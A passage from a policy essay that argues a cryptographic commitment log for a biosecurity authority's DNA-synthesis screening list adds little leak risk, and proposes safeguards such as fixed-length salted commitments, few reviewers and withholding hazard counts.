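Other critics would say that the log already records too much. A single leaked entry could help someone start a pandemic, while the benefit of the log is better supervision of an agency that may already be doing its job well. In their view, that benefit does not justify any added risk, which the authority can avoid by not logging hazardous material at all.

The log exists to expose an authority that leaves a dangerous virus off the list, so it protects against the same catastrophe that the critics fear. The chance that the log leads to a leak has to be weighed against the chance that an unwatched authority leaves a hazard uncovered. Nobody has good estimates of either, but the source of the added risk can be identified.

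A salted commitment adds very little to the risk of a leak compared with the people who read the entry. If each person who knows an entry has a 1% chance of leaking it over ten years, the risk is about 3% with three readers and about 11% with twelve. Outside review creates this risk with or without a log. This is a reason to have few reviewers and to let them read the file in a secure room instead of on their own computers.

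A log adds a risk of its own because nobody can delete an entry. If a clerk uploaded the hidden file instead of its commitment, the mistake would be permanent. The operator can prevent this by accepting only values of a fixed short length, such as 32 bytes, for the hidden part. An entire virus will not fit, but a short piece of one might, so the software that submits entries should also compute the commitment itself and give the clerk no field to type in.

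The fields published with the commitment could also attract unwelcome attention. Baum and colleagues want to avoid lending credibility to emerging threats by placing them on a public screening list, and an entry announcing three new hazards in March would have some of the same effect. For the file of new hazards, the authority should publish no counts or reasons and should begin daily commitments while the file is still empty, so that the first real entry does not stand out.

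IFP recommends keeping evaders unsure which suppliers might let an order through. To do this, the public log should record only what the authority has approved, and receipts from individual machines should go to inspectors. Outsiders could then no longer check for themselves whether machines match the log, and would have to rely on an aggregate figure from the inspectors, such as the share of machines that were up to date.

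Under these restrictions, an outsider would see only a 32-byte string each day and an occasional reviewer's verdict in the file of new hazards. Even this limited record stops the authority from inventing a better list after an outbreak.

The critics are right about information that the machine does not need. A synthesiser has to detect dangerous sequences, but it can do this without an explanation of why a virus spreads so well or how somebody might improve it. If the authority leaves such explanations out of the specification, it never has to log, copy or open them, and a reviewer who needs to understand an entry can ask the scientist who reported it.
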